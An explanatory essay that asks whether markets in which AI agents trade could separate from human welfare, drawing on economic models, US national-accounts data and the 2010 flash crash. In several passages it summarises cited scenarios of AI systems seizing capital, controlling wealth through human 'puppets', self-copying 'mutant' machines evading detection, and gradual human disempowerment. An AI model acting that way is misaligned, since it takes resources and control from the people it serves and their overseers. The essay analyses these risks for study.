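# Whether AI agent economies can separate from human welfare, and how the two could be kept tied together

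## What ties an economy to the people in it

An agent economy is the set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another, for example by paying each other for work, data or computing time. These markets are new, and most of the agents in them act for people or companies. Some economists and AI researchers ask whether this trade could grow into an economy that no longer serves people, in which output rises year after year but people don't benefit from it and can't redirect it. This outcome is called decoupling. Judging whether it could happen requires knowing what ties an economy to people now, which is easy to overlook because those ties have always existed.

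### Agents, principals and payments

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, such as searching, negotiating and paying, with little supervision. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia, gives the textbook criteria for an intelligent agent: it behaves autonomously, senses its environment and the other agents in it, acts on that environment, and has a goal. A chatbot that recommends a pair of running shoes does not meet these criteria, unlike a system that compares forty sellers, negotiates with one, orders the shoes and arranges the return if they don't fit.

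An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The term predates AI, and economists use it for anyone who has another party act for them, such as a house seller with an estate agent. They have long worried that the agent often knows more about what it is doing than the principal does, and may be pursuing a slightly different goal.

An agent usually pays with its principal's money, and the practical difficulty is proving to merchants and card networks that a person authorised the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with cryptographically signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user wants, such as running shoes under $120. A cart mandate covers the goods the agent has found, and a payment mandate links the user's approval to the charge. The money can then move by card, bank transfer or stablecoins,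 which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to hold their value steady against a currency such as the dollar. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have developed their own standard, which lets an agent fill a cart, start the checkout and pass on payment credentials. Under arrangements like these, each payment traces back to a principal. Much of the argument about decoupling concerns whether there could be agents that hold and spend money with no principal behind them.

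### The circular flow and the five ties

Introductory economics courses present the economy as a loop. Households sell their labour to firms and spend their wages on what firms make, and firms use that revenue to pay the next wages. The loop can serve people without anyone in it being benevolent, because a firm that makes things no household wants runs out of revenue, and if all firms stopped paying workers, they would soon have few customers.

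*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover, illustrates the point with coffee. A consumer in a rich country can count on finding a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly out of self-interest. The consumer can pay for it mainly because they also do useful work. People influence such a system explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and give to causes. They also have implicit influence, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more. Economies and states have needed human labour and thought to function, so even bad ones eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs.

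Coupling is the general term for the ties through which people receive an economy's output and influence what it produces. Five of these ties are worth distinguishing.

**Work.** People earn income by supplying labour. This also gives them leverage over employers, because they can strike, quit or stay out of a trade they think is harmful. They lose that leverage if employers have an alternative. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employers in an industry decent people won't work in could use competent AI instead.

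**Household spending** influences what an economy produces. When households buy less tobacco and more oat milk, farms and factories shift production to match without being told to. This tie weakens if households account for a smaller share of total spending. It may also weaken if software makes more of households' buying decisions, as recommendation systems already do in a small way.

**Ownership.** People own capital, meaning the buildings, machines, software and firms that produce things. They own it directly or through shares and pension funds, so some of them receive profits even from a firm with no employees. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could keep benefiting from growth this way even as labour's share of output fell towards zero. But many people own very little, and a right to a firm's profits is weaker than control of the firm. In a 2019 talk at the University of Virginia,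 *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, the economist Anton Korinek said that the leaders, members and shareholders of large organisations have only limited rights of control over them.

**Taxation.** States tax economic activity, spend the proceeds largely on their citizens, and answer to those citizens to varying degrees. A state that relies on taxes on wages has a reason to spend on its citizens and answer to them, because it needs a population able and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

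**Natural resources.** Machines need land, power and metals, which people own directly or through companies and governments. Owners can charge rent and legislatures can refuse permits, but owners can also sell. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities harder to afford even as total output grows. Tenants would be worse off, even if landowners profited for a while.

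These ties depend on one another. Wages pay for most household spending, so people who lost their work would also lose the power to steer production through what they buy, unless dividends, rents or public transfers replaced their wages. Firms that grow rich by replacing workers can also use the money to influence the policies that might have protected those workers. Decoupling means that all five ties weaken until an economy can grow without people gaining from it or being able to redirect it. Losing a single tie is not enough. If a country's citizens had no jobs but lived well on dividends they controlled, its economy would still be working for them. A related idea, permeability, is the extent to which events in an agent economy and the human economy affect each other.

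### The ties in figures

Statisticians already measure some of this coupling with three concepts, which a cup of coffee can illustrate. Suppose a farmer who buys no inputs sells beans to a roaster for $0.50. The roaster sells the roasted beans to a café for $1.50, and the café sells the finished cup for $4. Total sales come to $6, but $2 of that is from sales of the same beans from one business to another.

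A business's *value added* is the value of what it sells minus the value of the inputs it bought. The farmer adds $0.50, the roaster $1 and the café $2.50, for a total of $4. *Final demand* is spending on things bought for their own sake or for investment, rather than as inputs to something else for sale. Here it is the $4 spent on the cup, which equals total value added. The two totals also match for a whole country. The official note reproduced by DatasetIQ (2026) defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the value of what an economy produces minus what it uses up in production. GDP also equals the sum of consumer spending, private investment, government purchases and net exports.

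The *labour share* is the fraction of income paid for human work. If the three businesses pay $2.20 in wages between them, the labour share of the cup is 55%.

Final demand includes investment, such as the café's espresso machine, as well as the things people consume. An economy could in principle have plenty of final demand with very little of it coming from people who want something for themselves.

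Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at around 70% of GDP and labour's share at around 60%, and they describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. Their spending figure holds up, if rounded a little generously. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles the US national accounts, recorded shares between 67.7% and 68.1% from the start of 2023 to early 2024 in *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024). For 2025, the bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) add up to $20.9 trillion and its *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* (2026) stands at $30.8 trillion, which gives 68% again. (Both totals predate the revisions of September 2026.)

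The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) defines the labour share as the percentage of output that accrues to workers. Its preliminary estimate for the US nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2026 was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Employees' compensation also fell as a share of gross domestic income, from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026).

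The 60% figure can't be compared directly with the 53% and 51% figures because they cover different things. The nonfarm business measure leaves out government, where pay makes up most of recorded output. The compensation measure counts only employees' pay, so it misses what the self-employed earn from their own work. These differences in definition explain part of the gap between the figures, but they don't explain the decline within each series, which is hard to reconcile with a constant labour share.

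Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline in labour's share to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory jobs abroad and, more recently, to automation and potentially AI. According to the article, the gains have gone increasingly to business owners and shareholders. Those owners are people, directly or indirectly, which helps explain how consumer spending can stay at 68% of GDP while labour's share falls, because households also spend dividends, rents, pensions and public benefits. The US figures therefore show that work ties people to the economy less than it did and that ownership makes up for some of the loss, but they do not yet show people dropping out of the cycle of income and spending.

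Economists normally treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects in which humans invest. In a talk, Korinek proposed modelling economies that contain both by treating each as an entity that absorbs resources to maintain and improve itself and supplies something in return. Korinek relabelled the US accounts for the second quarter of 2018 on that basis and found that humans absorbed 68% of GDP (consumption, $13.9 trillion a year), machines 18% (investment, $3.6 trillion) and the two jointly 17% (government, $3.5 trillion). The shares exceed 100% mainly because the United States imports more than it exports, and the accounts subtract the difference. On the income side, Korinek assigned 84% of gross national product to humans and 16% to machines. The machines' share is what accountants call consumption of fixed capital, the wear and tear that owners must make good to keep their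 equipment running.

The split of spending in 2025 was almost the same as seven years earlier. Consumption was 68% of GDP, as noted above. Private investment was 17.7%, down from 18.6% in 2022, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual series on investment's share of GDP (2026). Government spending was 17.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 17.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's quarterly series on the government share (2026). By this measure, the share of the American economy going to machines was no larger in 2025 than it was seven years before.

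There are signs of a shift in 2026. The bureau's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) shows private investment in the third quarter about 11% higher in dollar terms than a year before, while its seasonally adjusted *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) shows consumer spending up about 6%. If investment kept growing faster than consumer spending, the machine share would rise. But one year is weak evidence of a trend, and investment rises and falls with the business cycle.

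Korinek's split is also imprecise in both directions. Investment includes new housing, which people live in, so some of what the split assigns to machines is really for humans. The larger error is probably that it undercounts what machines use. Korinek warned of "severe under-measurement", because most of that counts as intermediate spending. When a company pays a cloud provider to run ten thousand agents for a month, statisticians treat the bill as an input, so it enters GDP only as part of the price of whatever the company sells. Two agents could sell each other services all day, turn over billions of dollars, and add next to nothing to GDP. A stable 68% is therefore good evidence that human consumption still accounts for most final demand, but much weaker evidence of how much activity goes on between machines before the final sale.

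### The argument for decoupling

The case that an agent economy could separate from people works by removing the ties. Machines that needed neither workers nor customers would make work and spending dispensable. AI systems that held resources for themselves would get round ownership, including ownership of land and energy. Taxation would then be the last tie standing, and the argument denies that it would hold. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

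1. **Machines can sustain an economy alone.** AI systems and the equipment they run could produce, repair and replace everything their economy needs, with no human labour and no human buyers.

2. **Agents can come to control resources.** AI systems could direct the proceeds of capital for their own ends, with no human able to claim them, whether or not the law ever recognised them as owners.

3. **Their share will grow.** The fraction of all capital under such control, the agent-controlled share, would rise over time instead of settling at some small and harmless level.

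4. **People will be harmed.** As that share rose, people would lose something that matters to them, either their say over what the economy does or, in the worse case, their access to necessities such as food, energy and somewhere to live.

5. **Redistribution will not reach the gains.** Taxes and transfers among people move around what people hold, so they would miss wealth that had already passed into the control of AI systems.

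## What would count as an economy separating from people

Agent trade could grow for years while observers disagreed about whether it had separated from people. Some would point to the number of transactions, others to the people and companies that still owned the agents. Three questions would help to settle the dispute:

1. Who can claim the surplus, meaning what an activity earns beyond the cost of the inputs it buys?
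2. Whose wants set final demand?
3. Can people still redirect the activity, or stop it?

An economy has separated completely from people when no person can claim its surplus, no person's wants determine what it ultimately makes, and no person can change its course. People can claim the surplus through work, ownership and taxation. Household spending lets their wants influence what is made, and votes, strikes and control over land and power let them change the economy's course.

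### Claims, wants and control

The law usually determines who has a claim to an asset's benefits, but decoupling depends on who can actually get the money. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), a draft of international accounting rules, defines an asset's legal owner as the unit entitled in law to claim its benefits. That entitlement is worth little to someone who can't collect, such as an heir who has clear title to a digital wallet but doesn't know the password. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) allows for the reverse, in which AI systems direct the proceeds of capital without any title to it, for instance by working through human "puppets".

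Final demand is harder to trace, because some of it is investment. A café's espresso machine serves the people who drink the coffee, but a data centre that only designed more data centres would serve no one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either a consumption good for people or copies of itself. Some machines are "mutants" that tend to copy themselves faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The model assumes both the mutants and imperfect detection, so it shows that such an outcome is coherent but not that it is likely.

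People's wants can also lose influence while people are still paying. A shopping agent never has a complete description of what its user wants, so it makes mistakes. Hadfield and Koh explain that these mistakes don't distort prices if each consumer is small relative to the market and the agents' errors are independent and average zero. If millions of agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, the errors no longer cancel. They could then "decouple prices from preferences", and producers would respond to demand that didn't reflect what people wanted.

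People can keep the right to intervene in an economy after losing the ability to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end human life or human influence, distinguishes this formal authority from effective influence. A regulator might have full legal power to halt a market but no way to tell which of ten million agents to halt. Kulveit and colleagues think close oversight of AI labour may similarly fail because the work would be too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. It also matters whether people could recover their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

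### Degrees of separation

Each of the three answers can be partly yes and partly no. Growiec and colleagues use the Greek letter ζ (zeta) for the fraction of capital whose proceeds go to someone outside the population, whether foreigners or AI systems. If taxes and transfers are left aside, the capital income that reaches people is

(1 − ζ) × r × K

where K is the amount of capital and r is what each unit of it earns in a year. Suppose capital earns $100 billion a year and ζ is 0.1, so people receive $90 billion. If capital income then grows to $400 billion while ζ rises to 0.7, people receive $120 billion. They are richer than before, although their share has fallen from 90% to 30%. If ζ rises to 0.8 instead, they receive $80 billion, and are poorer than when they started in an economy that has quadrupled.

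Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth but lose economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Whether $80 billion would leave people absolutely disempowered depends on what food, energy and housing cost by then.

People can also lose one tie to the economy and keep another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises the possibility that humans stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their say over civilisation's direction. For example, a country might live on generous dividends from companies it could no longer steer. Conversely, a town might be able to vote to close a mine but receive none of its income. Economics can't settle which of these is worse, because the answer depends on how much someone values self-government relative to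 income.

### Inequality, unemployment, crashes and takeovers

Decoupling is different from economic inequality, and either can occur without the other. If one family owned every data centre and robot on Earth, inequality would be extreme, but a few people would still claim the surplus, spend it on things they wanted and decide what the machines did. A government could in principle tax them. By contrast, Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy, in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side. They expect that inequality among people might fall even as the human share of capital approached zero. A government that tracked only inequality among its citizens could mistake this for an improvement.

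Unemployment breaks only the link between people and the economy that comes from work. Decoupling could happen without unemployment if people kept working for each other in a stagnant human economy while nearly all growth took place in the AI agent economy.

People lose money in a financial crash because their savings, pensions and jobs depend on the markets that fall. A crash is therefore not a case of an economy separating from people, although it may look like one.

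A violent AI takeover would produce complete decoupling very quickly. In the scenario that Growiec and colleagues sketch, AI disregards human property rights, captures all physical capital and sets human incomes at whatever level it chooses, possibly zero. In the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, firms would hand decisions to AI one at a time because their competitors were doing so. This could happen without any seizure of property or coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power, and every contract involved could be valid.

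### Why a large volume of agent trade proves nothing

Reports of trade between agents usually give the number or value of transactions. Neither figure shows who the trade is for. Suppose agent A gathers data, buying no inputs, and sells it to agent B for $10. B sells an analysis to agent C for $12, and C sells a report to a person for $15.

Turnover, the sum of all sales, is $37, and $22 of that comes from sales between agents. Value added is $15 ($10 from A, $2 from B and $3 from C), all of which ends in a human purchase. An observer who looked only at turnover might wrongly conclude that agents had become one another's main customers. Turnover also depends on how many agents handle the work. If three agents shared B's job, passing the analysis along at $10.50 and $11 before selling it to C for $12, turnover would rise to $58.50 and value added would still be $15.

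The same is true of businesses run by people. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) describes gross output as mainly a measure of an industry's sales, including the sales to other industries that GDP leaves out. Private industries in the United States had gross output of $47.8 trillion at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). GDP for that year, which also includes government, was $30.8 trillion. The difference doesn't mean that American firms have separated from their customers.

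Value added is a better guide than turnover, but it can mislead too. Suppose C sells its report to A instead of to a person, and A uses it up gathering the next batch of data. A now spends $15 to earn $10, so its value added is minus $5, which cancels what B and C add. The ring of agents turns over $37 a round and contributes nothing to GDP. But if A keeps the report and consults it for years, accountants treat it as an investment and total value added is $15 again, although no person has bought anything. On a large scale this could resemble the "Hollow Economy" of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), in which booming measured activity hides a loss of human control.

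Statistics might also miss a decoupled economy. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international accounting standard, counts an activity as production only if an "institutional unit" takes responsibility for it. A companion chapter defines such a unit as an entity that can own assets and incur liabilities in its own right. Fish farming therefore counts as production, but the unmanaged growth of fish in international waters doesn't. The output of AI agents with no responsible person, company or government behind them wouldn't count either. If the agents worked through a shell company, their output would enter GDP like any other firm's.

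### How sealed an agent economy should be

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats separation as something people might want. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade, and classifies these economies by permeability and origin. Permeability is how far events inside and outside the economy affect each other. The origin is intentional if someone builds the economy for a purpose such as safe experiments, and emergent if the economy arises because many people and firms adopt agents.

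In an emergent and fully permeable agent economy, AI agents would take part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead towards something close to this. An intentional and impermeable one would be more like a laboratory, where a market could collapse or agents could cheat each other without any person losing money. Some impermeability might also arise by accident, if people and AI systems found it awkward to do business with each other. No single company or government can choose the overall level of permeability, because it also depends on what others allow their agents to do.

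They also argue that a fully impermeable agent economy "would be useless". In one of their examples, two people's agents try to book the same holiday accommodation, and one agent pays the other to compromise on some of its preferences. The payment makes sense only because somebody will eventually stay in the room. Agents must therefore deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point, and any currency made for agents must somehow connect to ordinary money.

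The main reason to seal off an agent economy, even partly, is to prevent contagion, the spread of a crisis from agent markets to everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues use the example of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?*, US share indices fell by 9% and lost over a trillion dollars in value within 30 minutes. Staff at the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the sequence of events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

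At 2:32 p.m., with markets already volatile, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the group was selling them to hedge shares it held. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs react in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first, as did other buyers. Some of those buyers sold the matching shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45, standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

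The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. But there were still few buyers for some individual shares and funds, and many of the sell orders for these were automatic orders from small investors. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

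Tomašev and colleagues attribute the crash to automated trading algorithms, which is too simple if it implies that the fastest programs suddenly began trading erratically. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini account over four days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together, short-term intermediaries never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb little of a 75,000-contract sale. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues had concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The 9% rule was also poorly designed, because it made the algorithm sell faster whenever others traded more, and high turnover does not necessarily mean there are plenty of willing buyers.

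Partial insulation might have protected the small investors, but the channels that carry losses out of a market also carry gains. If a government banned pension funds from owning anything exposed to agent markets, pensioners would be safer in a crash but would receive none of the profits. If agent markets then came to produce most of the world's output, pensioners would have claims only on the small remainder, and the ban would have helped to decouple their welfare from the economy.

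High permeability doesn't guarantee that people benefit, either. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that job displacement may be the biggest challenge of a permeable agent economy. An agent economy could also buy up land, electricity and chips from the human economy and send little back. What flows in each direction therefore matters more than the total flow. The five-second trading pause in 2010 is a useful precedent because it interrupted a chain of falling prices without cutting off anyone's ownership or profits.

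### Hard cases

Five cases, three of them hypothetical, show how the three questions work in practice.

| Case | Status | Who can claim the surplus? | Whose wants set final demand? | Can people redirect or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension fund run wholly by agents | Hypothetical | Its members | The members', when they spend their pensions | Yes, if trustees or regulators can replace the agents |
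| Trading program whose owner has died | Hypothetical | The heirs, if they can find and open the account | Nobody's, while it reinvests everything | Yes, if a broker or exchange can close the account |
| Agents that barter computing time and never use money | Hypothetical | Whoever owns the computers | Depends on what the computing is for | Yes, if the owners can switch the machines off |
| Foreign-owned oil enclave | Real | Foreign shareholders, and the host state through taxes and royalties | Mostly those of buyers abroad | Yes, through the host state |
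| High-frequency trading | Real | The trading firms' owners | The owners', when they spend the profits | Yes, exchanges and regulators can halt it |

High-frequency trading is the easiest case to judge. It runs too fast for anyone to follow, but it has not separated from people, because they collect the profits and can halt the trading.

The pension fund is also still tied to people, even though no person works there. Human control is the weakest part of that tie. If the trustees approved whatever the agents proposed because they couldn't evaluate it, they would be in charge in name only. The agents would presumably vote the fund's shares as well, making the boards of other companies partly accountable to them.

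The program whose owner has died comes closest to real decoupling, though on a tiny scale. A lost password is enough to put it beyond human control, even if it has no legal rights or desires. At a return of 5% a year, $1 million left alone for fifty years grows to about $11.5 million, and nobody benefits unless an heir turns up or a court finds a way to access the money.

The bartering agents show that money is a poor test of whether an economy has separated from people. If two hospitals' agents swapped idle computing time so that each could analyse scans at its busiest hours, the trade would help patients without any payment. If programs made the same swap only to produce more copies of themselves, it would help nobody, and a regulator who monitored payments would miss both trades.

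The oil enclave is the closest existing parallel to what people fear from AI. Growiec and colleagues observe that inequality within a country is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains, and they use the same ζ for both. The parallel fails for the world as a whole. Oil income that leaves one country goes to owners in another, so Growiec and colleagues set the foreign-owned fraction to zero when they consider global policy. An AI-controlled fraction could be above zero in every country at once, with no population receiving the proceeds.

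## Whether machines could sustain an economy without human workers or buyers

The argument for decoupling starts from the premise that machines could sustain an economy alone. This premise combines a technological claim that machines could do all the necessary work with an economic claim that production would continue if people bought nothing. Most published objections are to the economic claim, although it is easier to defend than the technological one.

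### Steel, robots and the owners of the ore

In the 2016 Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander described a simple machine economy made up of two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and produces steel. Each will sell its product for money, or for the other's product if the price is low enough. The two could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots that nobody else wanted.

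Alexander doubted that this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, later ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should ultimately serve some human demand. People should also be the "stockholders of last resort", because somebody had to provide the original money. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have little reason to. The remaining possibility was that a loop could start by accident. Alexander's example was a pair of bidding algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. But those algorithms only changed a price, and it would be much harder for two companies to start mining ore for each other by mistake.

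The economist Robert Murphy replied in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank. Murphy raised two objections as quibbles. A loop with no waste would violate the laws of thermodynamics, and it would earn no return if a unit of steel always had the same value as a unit of robots, which would be odd in a world with positive interest rates. Murphy's main objection was that somebody owns the iron ore. If people own the raw materials, robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without permission. Murphy also argued that any firm, whoever or whatever runs it, has to satisfy paying customers to stay in business.

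The thermodynamic point rules out a loop with no outside supply of energy and materials, but mines and sunlight are outside supplies. The point about returns is wrong, as the arithmetic below shows. Ownership is a serious obstacle, but owners can sell. A reader raised this under Murphy (2016), in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, asking what would stop very efficient robots from buying up the land and raw materials. Murphy answered that somebody would first have to set the robots free on purpose, so the result would not be an accident, and that humanity hardly needed to worry about it. That is a reply about how a loop might start. It gives no reason why a loop would stop once it was running. (Whether AI systems could hold land or ore at all is a separate question of law and practical control.)

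### Machines that make machines

Economists were arguing about this long before computers. Around 1900 Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, claimed that an economy could keep growing while consumption fell, because firms that invested their profits in machinery would be customers for one another. In 1905 he imagined machines replacing every worker except one, who would run all the machinery to make new machines, along with consumer goods for the owners. In his view, crises happen when industries grow out of proportion to one another, for example when steelmakers produce more than machine builders have planned to buy, and not merely because people consume too little.

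Other socialist writers thought this absurd. Karl Kautsky insisted that production is ultimately for human consumption. Rosa Luxemburg asked why capitalists would make machines only to make more machines, and compared the process to a merry-go-round turning in empty air. That is a good objection if the investors are people, who usually want to spend their money eventually or leave it to someone who will. It has less force against a program set to reinvest its earnings, which will keep doing so whether or not anybody still wants the result.

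Novelists and scientists reached the same idea by imagining machines that reproduce. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of this literature, includes the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines would probably take good care of people, at least while the machines needed people to maintain and reproduce them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that at some stage we should expect machines to take control, as described in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

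Andrew Critch and David Krueger cite that lecture in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), which lists the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. They worry that people the economy no longer needs will lose the bargaining power to demand a share of its resources. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes displacement in a story set in 2030, in which robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and industries where robots serve robots come to dominate the stock market. The story assumes that the robots are legal persons. It illustrates a possible end state but offers no evidence that an economy could reach it.

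### The arithmetic of a closed loop

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s how fast an economy can grow if it feeds its output back into production. The economy in von Neumann's model is a set of processes, each of which turns some goods into others over one period. Let x list how intensively each process runs, let the table A show what each process uses up, and let the table B show what it makes. The economy can grow by a factor g each period if

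Bx ≥ gAx

for every good. In words, the economy makes at least g times as much of each good as it has just used, so every process can run g times as intensively next time. Von Neumann proved that there is a highest possible g and that, under the model's assumptions, it equals one plus the interest rate.

Von Neumann's model represents workers only by the food and other necessities they consume, and all remaining output goes into expansion. A process without workers is therefore one without these necessities among its inputs, and the mathematics is unchanged. The model also assumes unlimited natural resources.

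Alexander's loop fits this scheme. Suppose each robot produces 1 tonne of steel a year, a new robot takes 4 tonnes, and 5% of robots wear out each year. People take a share c of the steel for their own use, and the rest goes into new robots. The number of robots is then multiplied each year by

0.95 + 0.25 × (1 − c)

The 0.95 is the robots that survive, and the 0.25 is there because each tonne makes a quarter of a robot. Starting with 1,000 robots gives these results:

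| Share people take (c) | Yearly multiplier | Robots after 20 years | Steel people then get each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | about 38,300 | none |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | about 6,700 | about 2,700 tonnes |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 800 tonnes |

If people take more than 80%, the stock of robots shrinks. Human consumption slows this economy's growth and is not needed for it. In the top row, the robot builders use all the steel even though there are no consumers.

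The example also counters Murphy's point about returns. A robot takes 4 tonnes of steel to build and produces 1 tonne a year, of which 0.2 tonnes covers its wear. The other 0.8 tonnes is a return of 20% a year, even though a robot is always worth the same amount of steel. Murphy's conclusion would hold only if a robot produced no more steel over its lifetime than it took to build. In the example, a robot lasts 20 years on average and produces five times that amount.

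### Limited ore and Korinek's frontier

Suppose the mine can yield at most 10,000 tonnes a year. If people take nothing, the robots reach this limit in the thirteenth year. Of the 10,000 robots needed to mine that much, 500 wear out each year. Replacing them takes 2,000 tonnes, which leaves 8,000. Any additional robots would have no ore to mine but would still wear out.

| Robots kept in service | Steel produced a year | Steel used to replace robots | Steel left for people |
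|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 tonnes | 2,000 tonnes | 8,000 tonnes |
| 30,000 | 10,000 tonnes | 6,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| 50,000 | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes | none |

Each additional robot leaves more steel for people until there are 10,000 robots, after which each one leaves less. Recycling worn-out robots would raise the numbers without changing the pattern.

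Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, sets out a general model with this structure. Like Korinek's relabelling of the US accounts, it treats people and machines alike. Markets clear when what the two groups absorb adds up to what the economy produces:

X_h + X_m = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h and X_m are the output that humans and machines use to maintain themselves, improve or multiply. L_h and L_m are the labour they supply, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. T is a factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land. Each population grows at a rate given by its own growth function.

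Korinek then draws an "absorption frontier", the set of all combinations of human and machine populations that the economy could sustain in a steady state. If machines are not very productive, they compete with people, and more machines mean fewer people. A robot that produced only 0.1 tonnes of steel a year but needed 0.2 tonnes for upkeep would leave less for people from the start. More productive machines become "symbiotic for humans", as the first 10,000 robots in the table are. An economy's position on the frontier depends on who controls its resources.

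One end of the frontier has machines and no people. Korinek concludes that such an economy is feasible, and notes that machines don't need to be conscious to absorb resources. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that humans "won't be needed for it to function". The conclusion holds within the model, but it depends on the technological assumption that machines can produce output without human labour (F > 0 when human labour is zero). If even one essential task still needs a person, output without people is zero and the frontier no longer includes a machine-only economy.

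### Whether production would run out of buyers

A common objection is that firms which replace their workers destroy their own customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, have worked this out in detail. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how many of its tasks to give to AI. A worker who loses a job recovers part of the lost income elsewhere and spends less on the product. The sales lost for each automated task are

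ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, η is the share of income that the worker recovers, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the product.

If the wage is $100, AI costs $30, η is 0.3 and λ is 0.5, automating a task saves a firm $70 and removes $35 of spending. With ten firms in the market, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of that spending, and its rivals lose the rest. If the cost of fitting AI into the business also rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest, each firm will automate 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would make more money if they stopped at 35%. Foreseeing the lost spending doesn't change this, because 66.5% is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

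Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the extreme case as "boundless productivity and zero demand", but their equations don't support that claim. In the basic model, a firm produces the same amount whether people or machines do the work, so lost spending lowers the price but not the quantity. The model also includes some demand that doesn't depend on these workers' wages. It shows that competing firms could automate too much for their own good, which would be a real problem, but it can't show that production would stop.

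Its result also depends on what owners do with their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend nothing on the product. When that assumption is relaxed, the incentive to automate too much disappears if owners spend at least ℓ/s of their profits on the product, where s is the saving on each task. In the example that is $35/$70, or half. If automation removes more spending than it saves in costs, even spending all the profits would not be enough. But the model covers a single period and has no investment, so it leaves out firms that buy machines, which are the customers a machine economy would rely on.

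In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Imas describes a case in which output falls. On an island where machines do all the work, the owners want 10 fish and 10 coconuts each, or 200 units in total. The machines could produce 10,000, but the workers they replaced have no money and the owners want nothing more, so most of the machines stand idle. The collapse depends on the owners' limited wants. If they also wanted boats, or more machines to build a second harbour, they would put the idle machines to work.

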